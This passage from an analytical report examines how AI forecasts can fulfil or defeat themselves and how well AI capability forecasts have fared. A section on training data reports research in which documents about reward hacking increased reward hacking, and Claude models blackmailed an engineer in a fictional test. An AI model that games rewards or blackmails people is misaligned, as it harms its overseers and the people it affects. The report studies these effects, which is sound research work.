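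There can also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (like drivers avoiding a traffic jam), from "trackers", who do the same (like depositors in a bank run). AI companies are trackers if each would cut safety testing only if it expected its rivals to. A fully believed forecast that all of them will cut testing would then come true, and so would a forecast that none will, so the forecaster would in effect be choosing between the two outcomes.

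### Whether repeated forecasts settle down

A forecaster who publishes regularly could try to find the correct forecast by trial and error, each time publishing the figure that would have been right last time. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

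In their framework, retraining a model on the results of its own predictions settles down if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly outcomes react to a change in the model, γ how sharply the penalty for error curves around the best prediction, and β how quickly the slope of that penalty can change. For a single number graded by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the forecasts settle down if a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point.

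Both invented cases meet this condition, because each point of change in the forecast moves the outcome by half a point. If the institute first forecasts a 60% chance of an accident, its next forecasts are 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and the distance from 40% halves each time. If each point moved the outcome by 1.2 points in the opposite direction, a forecast of 50% would lead to 28%, then 54%, then 23%, and the errors would keep growing.

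This result assumes that the same forecast always produces the same reaction. That is doubtful for AI, where a forecast that barely worried anyone in 2023 might lead to new laws in 2027.

Settling down also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the prediction with the largest expected error. A forecaster who understands its own influence may also score better by being slightly dishonest. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of an event is 70% plus 0.2 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The honest forecast is 75%, which makes the actual chance 75%. Publishing 83% raises the actual chance to only 77%, so the forecast is too high, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.188 to 0.183 because the event is more certain and so easier to predict. An AI company whose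 reputation or bonuses depended on such a score would have a small incentive to exaggerate.

### When people rely too heavily on a public forecast

Even an honest forecast can do harm if people follow it too closely. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to fit the true state of the world but also to match what everyone else does. Each person has a private estimate and sees the same public forecast. Because they know that everyone else has seen the forecast too, it is a better guide than their private estimate to what others will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

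The weight on the public forecast is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the public forecast, defined as one divided by the variance of its error, and β is now the precision of each private estimate. The importance of matching other people, r, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.75, so each private estimate is four times as precise as the public forecast. Accuracy alone would justify a weight of 20% on the public forecast, but people give it 50%. Their average squared error would be 0.25 with no public forecast. It rises to 0.31 with one, although it would fall to 0.20 if they gave the forecast a weight of 20%.

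Many readers took the paper as a warning against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model actually supports openness. Making a public forecast more precise does harm only if

α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

and the right-hand side is never more than one-eighth. The typical error of the public forecast would therefore have to be at least 2.8 times that of a private estimate. This is unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does.

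The test for whether to publish a forecast at all is stricter than the test for whether to make a published one more precise. Publishing is better than silence only if α is greater than β(2r − 1). In the worked example, α is one-quarter of β and would have to be more than half, so silence is better, even though making a published forecast more precise would help. Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that this threshold is high when r is close to 1. If r is 0.95, the public forecast must be more than 90% as precise as the private estimates.

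Which side's argument applies to AI forecasts depends on who reads them. Most officials, investors and members of the public have very little private information about unreleased models, so β is close to zero for them and almost any honest forecast helps. Svensson's argument is convincing for these readers, and strongest if the forecast comes from a company with inside knowledge.

The companies are closer to Morris and Shin's case. They know much more about their own models than a safety institute without inside access does, and each cares a lot about what its rivals will do. A company that sees slow progress in its own data might still speed up after a public forecast of fast progress, because it expects its rivals to believe the forecast. However, private information is useful here only if it concerns the thing being forecast. A company may know a lot about its own models but very little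 about its competitors', so a forecast for the whole industry could be more precise than the company's own information.

Morris and colleagues also warn that if a central bank shapes market beliefs too successfully, it will look to the market for information and see "merely its own reflection". AI forecasters who survey company staff face the same danger if the staff take their predicted dates from published forecasts. A company can also act on its information without publishing it. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publishing is considerably stronger in a model where the central bank can act directly on the economy as well as make announcements.

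### Moore's law as an industry plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s the semiconductor industry based a roadmap on the trend. It set out the chip features manufacturers expected to need in each future year and listed the problems with no known solution. The roadmap began in the United States, became international in the late 1990s and ended in 2016.

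Moore's law may have helped to fulfil itself, and Moore himself came to describe it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, all of which take years to develop. A supplier that expected the others to be ready on time had good reason to be ready too, and a chipmaker that planned for slower progress risked falling behind.

There is fairly strong evidence that the roadmap coordinated the industry, because companies openly used it for planning, but only weak evidence that it made chips improve faster. The trend was more than 25 years old when the first roadmap appeared. Companies moved faster than the roadmap in the late 1990s, and progress slowed in the 2010s even though the whole industry wanted the trend to continue. There was also no separate chip industry that lacked a roadmap and could serve as a comparison.

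METR's time-horizon trend could help bring about its own continuation. If chip suppliers, power companies and AI developers all plan for the time horizon to double every four months, they will build what such growth requires. Anyone who later grades the forecast could then mistake the effects of this planning for the forecaster's skill.

### Epidemic warnings

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The agency also calculated that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date if 70% of patients received care in treatment units or other settings that limited the spread. The entire West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

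There is strong evidence that precautions helped to end the epidemic but little evidence that the forecast caused most of them, although it looks like a very successful self-defeating forecast. Foreign governments did send much more help that autumn, but cases in Liberia were falling before most of the treatment units built by the US military had opened, and those units treated few Ebola patients. People in Liberia had also seen the disease kill their neighbours, and many changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

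The link between forecast and policy is clearer for COVID-19. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The government, which had seen the group's work, ordered a lockdown a week later. But ministers were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy, and would probably have acted eventually without the estimate.

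The public would have reacted too. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared visits to US businesses on either side of boundaries between areas with different restrictions. Visits fell by about 60%, but legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. Most people stayed away by choice, in response to the deaths and the news as well as to any forecasts. The 510,000 figure was useful for showing what was at stake, but it was never a realistic prediction, although critics later judged it as one and called it a failed forecast.

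### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was already ahead, and by 1967 its Minuteman missiles alone numbered 1,000.

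The forecast would have been wrong even if the United States had ignored it, because the Soviet Union had not built the missiles. But it may have helped bring about what it predicted, since the Soviet Union built up a very large missile force later in the 1960s, partly to catch up with the United States.

The best evidence for the first step is a 1967 speech by Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw the American build-up. He said that the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if its information about Soviet plans had been more accurate. But the government kept building after it learned that the gap did not exist, so rivalry between the armed services and domestic politics must have mattered too. The second step is harder to establish because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to expand, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

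This is the most worrying precedent for AI. A forecast that a rival country is about to build a dangerous system could start a race even if the rival is far behind, and secrecy would make the mistake hard to correct. A wide error band on the Soviet forecast might have weakened the political case for a build-up, though it would also have shown that a very large Soviet force was possible.

### Did AI timelines cause investment and racing?

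Many people suspect that forecasts of powerful AI have sped up its arrival. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's firsthand account is useful, but it concerns Yudkowsky's general influence rather than a dated forecast, and Altman may have made the claim partly because it was ironic.

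The forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* collects other suspected cases. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which argued that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The thread does not test whether the essays changed anyone's plans. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

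The scenario *AI 2027* attracted similar criticism because it describes a race between the United States and China that ends in disaster. Its authors hoped that powerful readers would try to avoid the disaster, while critics feared that they would try to win the race. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but his remark does not show which lesson he drew, if any.

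The causal evidence in all these cases is weak. Investors and forecasters both react to better models, so investment would rise and forecast timelines would shorten even if nobody read the forecasts. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a company changed its budget because of a forecast, or a comparison of similar investors who did and did not see one. Forecasts could still plausibly matter, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will pay off only if AI keeps improving.

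### Models trained on text about misbehaving AI

AI forecasts may also influence their outcomes in a way that inflation forecasts can't. Language models learn from internet text, which includes predictions that AI will deceive people and seek power. A model trained on such predictions might behave as they describe. The researcher Alex Turner described this concern in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* and called for experiments.

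Anthropic researchers had published an early test that January. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on two sets of invented documents about Claude and reward hacking, or getting a high score by violating the intent of a task. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never did it. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second.

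The effect was real, but one of the other models showed no increase, and realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests. Smaller effects sometimes remained. The documents also contained up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), all about a single named model, which is far more concentrated than ordinary writing about AI.

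Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios that offered a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training to be a helpful assistant.

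| Training text | Scenarios the invented documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best available evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. Adding more negative text had little effect, and none on new scenarios. After all four models had the same assistant training, the one trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of positive stories lasted through this training. When both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on positive stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

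These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the idea on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI trained copies of it on 230,000 of the same good or bad documents and then trained them to reason, with no safety training. The copies differed as expected on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. In realistic conversations and tasks they did not differ consistently, and the copy trained on bad behaviour sometimes did better.

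Anthropic got more lasting effects with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. It concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how AI behaves. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

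Anthropic made a bolder claim when it announced this work. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* fairly objects that the experiments did not show this, since good stories can improve a model even if bad ones did not cause its misbehaviour. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence about the cause. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper, calls the overall evidence mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

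AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to the charge that the group's *AI 2027* scenario might cause the misbehaviour it describes. It argues that later training shapes a model's values more than internet text does, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies can remove harmful text from their training data. Tice and colleagues, who based one of their test questions on a passage from *AI 2027*, have since weakened the first argument slightly by finding that some effects of early training last.

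The second argument still seems right for a single publication. A 20,000-word forecast is roughly 27,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented text, roughly 200,000 times as much. A routine forecast would also consist mostly of numbers, with few stories for a model to imitate. The concern applies more to the whole body of writing about dangerous AI, which one issuer can hardly change.

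### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to publish two conditional forecasts instead of one unconditional forecast. In the example of the training ban, the institute could forecast an accident if the government does nothing and no accident if it imposes the ban. Both forecasts can be correct, even though no single unconditional forecast can. The Ebola estimates had this form. However, only one condition will occur, so nobody can directly grade the other forecast. If people always acted, an issuer could exaggerate the danger of inaction without being caught.

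Alternatively, the issuer could publish one forecast and state the response it assumes. For example, it could say, "We put the chance of a serious accident at 40%, assuming that companies double their monitoring after reading this." Readers could later check whether monitoring had doubled, and the issuer would gradually learn how people react. However, a company that reads this may expect its rivals to take the precautions and decide not to take them itself. The stated response would matter more if governments tied limits on AI development to the quantity being forecast.

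An institute can remove a forecast's influence on the outcome altogether by giving the forecast to an auditor in a sealed file and publishing it after the outcome is known. This gives a clean test of the institute's skill but warns nobody. As a compromise, it could publish most forecasts at once and seal a few chosen at random. With enough forecasts, the institute could compare the two groups and estimate how much publication changes outcomes. It should not seal warnings of serious danger, so it would learn least about the effect of publishing its most important forecasts. Sharing sealed forecasts only with governments would allow some precautions but give insiders information they could misuse.

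Smaller revisions can help when reactions are strong. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that slow a model's retraining to prevent large jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn step by step from past errors also settles down. In the unstable example above, where each point of change in the forecast moved the outcome by 1.2 points, an institute that moved only halfway towards the last outcome would go from 50% to 39% and then to 40.1%. But if a new model had changed the risk, smaller revisions would also make the institute slow to report it. Bernanke found this weakness in forecasts built by small adjustments.

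*Consider keeping your threat models private* suggests limiting public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or especially catastrophic, because of its effect on AI models. This might make sense for a detailed method of evading safeguards, but withholding a probability or an incident rate would deprive the public of a warning for a very small benefit. AI developers are better placed to address this effect by filtering their training data or adding good examples. Adding good examples worked better than filtering in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, but it lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

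## How well forecasts of AI capability have done

Forecasts of AI capability have missed in both directions, but the largest errors came from expecting too little. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics in 2021 and 2022, came closer in 2025, and guessed too low again in early 2026. Few of them published error bands that have since been checked against results, so there is little evidence on how wide the bands on AI forecasts should be. Checking forecasts is also getting harder, because the best models now solve nearly all the longest tasks in the main tests.

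### The UK institute's changing estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with an 80% chance of success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, gives both figures and reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and it stressed that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

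If AISI had used the curve as a forecast, its prediction for growth over a year would have risen from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold within three months, because its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7. AISI also checked how much the newer estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth over a year. A forecaster who treated that range as an error band would have excluded the 2.8-fold growth implied by the earlier estimate.

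The band would also have failed on the other side. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025. Nine months of growth would bring this to 35 minutes at the older rate, or to 60 minutes at the newer rate, with a band of 56 to 73 minutes. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the frontier at roughly two hours under the same computing limit. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model on these tasks when it came out, but the gap is large.

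AISI's check shows that no single model produced the trend, but not whether the next models will follow it. A better guide to that is how much the estimate changed between editions, which was a factor of 1.7. If the doubling time could change by that factor again in either direction, it would be between 2.8 and 8 months, and a year's growth would be between 2.8 and 20 times. One revision is a very weak basis for a band, and this band also leaves out uncertainty about the starting point. Still, it would have represented the uncertainty more honestly than the narrow band did, and would have given officials reason to plan for at least a near-tripling in a year.

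### Doubling times from other tests

Other researchers have measured cyber skills in a similar way. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate of roughly 5 months, which was much closer to AISI's February figure than AISI's own November figure was. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports two estimates by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten security professionals. The table lists these estimates beside METR's.

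| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, since 2019 | Software | 196 days | 3.6 times |
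| METR, since 2023 | Software | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | Software | 89 days | 17 times |

Estimates that start from later years consistently give shorter doubling times. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for its doubling time since 2023, which excludes its own estimate of 89 days since 2024. The interval reflects only how much the fitted rate might vary with a different set of tasks. Forecasters must still decide which years are the best guide to the next one, and that decision matters more than the interval.

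AISI calculates that METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks at 80% reliability since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. This agreement is encouraging because two tests with different tasks are less likely to share an error than two analyses of the same test. But cyber and software skills overlap, and both groups test many of the same models, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

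By late October 2026 AISI had published no newer doubling time, but its July study showed that the trend depends on how much computing a model may use on each task, which AISI had capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, the frontier horizon was 14 hours instead of two, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A trend 60% steeper than one doubling every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

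The computing limit matters more for newer models because they make better use of extra computing. It also stops models from finishing the longest tasks first. No model could finish a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A forecast of the horizon therefore has to state the computing limit, because the same forecast could be right at one limit and badly wrong at another.

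### The early forecasts were far too low

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting competition on four AI tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% by the same date, and the best result was 68%.

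Both outcomes were outside the forecasters' 90% bands. If the bands had been calibrated and the four outcomes independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the outcomes were not independent, since large language models drove the gains on both tests, so the count alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence, because the forecasters missed by almost three years on a one-year forecast. They were too optimistic about another test, of whether models can resist deliberately misleading images.

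The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, and 80 subject-matter experts. It later reported the average probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
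| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters on every question, but still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. AI systems have since begun proving new research results. Forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark could not have reflected this progress, because those scores stop at 100%.

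These results should make an issuer wary of relying on general forecasting skill. They don't prove that superforecasters are worse at forecasting AI, because expecting fast progress was an advantage on all four questions. If progress had stalled in 2023, the same experts would have overestimated it.

### Closer in 2025, then behind again

The errors became smaller in 2025, and their direction was more mixed. AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public, began a yearly forecasting survey at the end of 2024. Participants came fairly close on most of the 2025 test scores, though they sometimes guessed too high. They expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies reached. The 2026 survey can't be graded until the year ends, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, has too short a record to judge.

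*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found that progress on the quantities it could measure ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Earlier, in the comments on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of the month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the best model had 75%. Another noted that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had a horizon of little more than an hour.

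The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also considered faster progress plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, when it was in fact a little over 2 hours. This was an informal view, but it shows that informed observers don't always underestimate progress.

By early 2026, forecasts were underestimating progress instead. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, with ten months of the year left, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.

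Another forecast became outdated even faster. It was for a different time horizon, measured on tasks that a model must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that this OpenAI model's horizon is roughly between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Within months of the forecast, even the low end of the wider range had passed the 2028 figure.

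The 2026 cases may exaggerate the problem, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that has failed badly. But forecasts went from too fast to too slow within about a year, so an issuer that corrects for a known bias may make its next forecast worse. For example, a forecaster who responded to *AI 2027* by cutting every growth rate by a third would have done worse in 2026.

### Surveys about the distant future

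Forecasts of AGI, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, cannot yet be checked against outcomes, so researchers can only track how the forecasts change. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

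Steady revisions in one direction suggest bias, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier. But a single surprise, the sudden success of chatbots, may explain much of the movement here, so the different methods do not give fully independent evidence of bias.

The same review shows that a single date deserves little weight, because rewording the question shifts the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge calibration. They still find some inputs informative, such as trends in computing power and investment, and these would be easier to forecast a year ahead than AGI.

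Early results give an issuer little reason to expect better forecasts from AI itself. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 correctly chose the method that would lead to an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, which is no better than chance. On average, all six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months.

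Part of that delay comes from the test's design. The test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a model could guess years too late but only slightly too early. Grading AI forecasts against famous past breakthroughs introduces the same bias, because it leaves out the breakthroughs that never came.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, testers need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. If the model succeeds at every task, the data put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. AISI's narrow cyber tests have only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

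METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's January forecast had a 60% band of about 15 to 40 hours, so almost all of it lay above what those tasks could reliably measure. METR had also not published horizons for several newer models. A forecaster can't assume that the highest published figure is the frontier, because the strongest model may be one that METR could not measure.

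Testers can write longer tasks, but this takes time. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. Sarma and colleagues find that leading AI tests often reach this point within two years of release. An issuer that forecasts two years ahead should therefore expect to need a new test before the forecast comes due.

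METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the results useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. A forecast of the time horizon may be of little help in predicting how soon AI will be able to choose a good research question.

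### How much the ruler moves

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell in January 2026 because its new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. Those estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, tried to link the two versions using seven models that METR had measured on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A tenfold rise on the old version would therefore be about a 16-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who combined old and new figures without adjustment could mistake this difference in scale for faster progress. Costa estimates that detecting even a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models measured on both versions,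 far more than testers usually have.

Human completion times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed the task and a researcher estimated its length, 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest estimated lengths are the most likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that a different correction, accounting for people's failed attempts, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

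A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 if it leaves out publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Better results can even lower the estimate. When METR recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which increases the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

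An issuer could reduce these problems by forecasting something closer to the raw data, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that the best model will complete. Such a forecast would be easier to grade but harder to understand, and it would stop being useful once models completed nearly all the tasks.

### What outsiders cannot see

Many forecasts assume that capability follows the computing power used in training. To test this, researchers need measures of both for the same models. Costa examined public records for 62 systems up to August 2026 and found both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for only seven. The gaps are systematic. Companies had released no usable compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR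 time horizon.

Seven models are too few to separate the effect of more computing from the effects of better algorithms or training data. Costa had planned to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. AI companies know how much computing they use, so this obstacle is much smaller for them.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the records (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks or scoring favour some kinds of model, most of these results share the error. The percentage applies only to Costa's sample, which was chosen partly for having the data needed for the planned analysis. The concern is still reasonable, and it makes AISI's separate cyber tests valuable.

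### The case for short-range forecasts

An issuer could be useful by forecasting measured capability three to six months ahead, without predicting AGI. A simple trend would have done this fairly well if the issuer had chosen the right growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. The table extends this using the long-run doubling time of seven months that METR published in March 2025 and the shorter doubling time of about four months that data since 2024 suggested.

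| Later model | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 9 months later | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, just over 11 months later | 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours |

A band from half to double the forecast would have contained both results if the forecast used the faster rate, but neither if it used the slower one. Nobody knew in March 2025 that the faster rate would last, but METR had already noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so a forecaster could have used a wider band that covered both rates.

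Forecasters can do better still over very short periods by using other test scores. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos from its general test scores, using a relationship fitted to 14 earlier reasoning models. A month later METR reported at least 16 hours. The success is modest because Mythos already existed and METR's interval was wide, but it shows how an issuer could quickly estimate a missing measurement.

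An issuer could also forecast the horizon's growth instead of its level. Since errors in human times barely affect doubling times, a growth forecast made and graded on one version of the test could avoid much of the measurement error described above. For example, an issuer could forecast that the horizon will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in six months without being sure whether it started at 10 hours or 20.

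### If the trend breaks

The main objection to such forecasts is that AI may now be speeding up its own development. If so, an uncertainty range based on past errors would be too narrow just when an accurate warning mattered most. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is the best public evidence of this. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) gives METR's interval for the overall acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz estimates that this put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast a year earlier.

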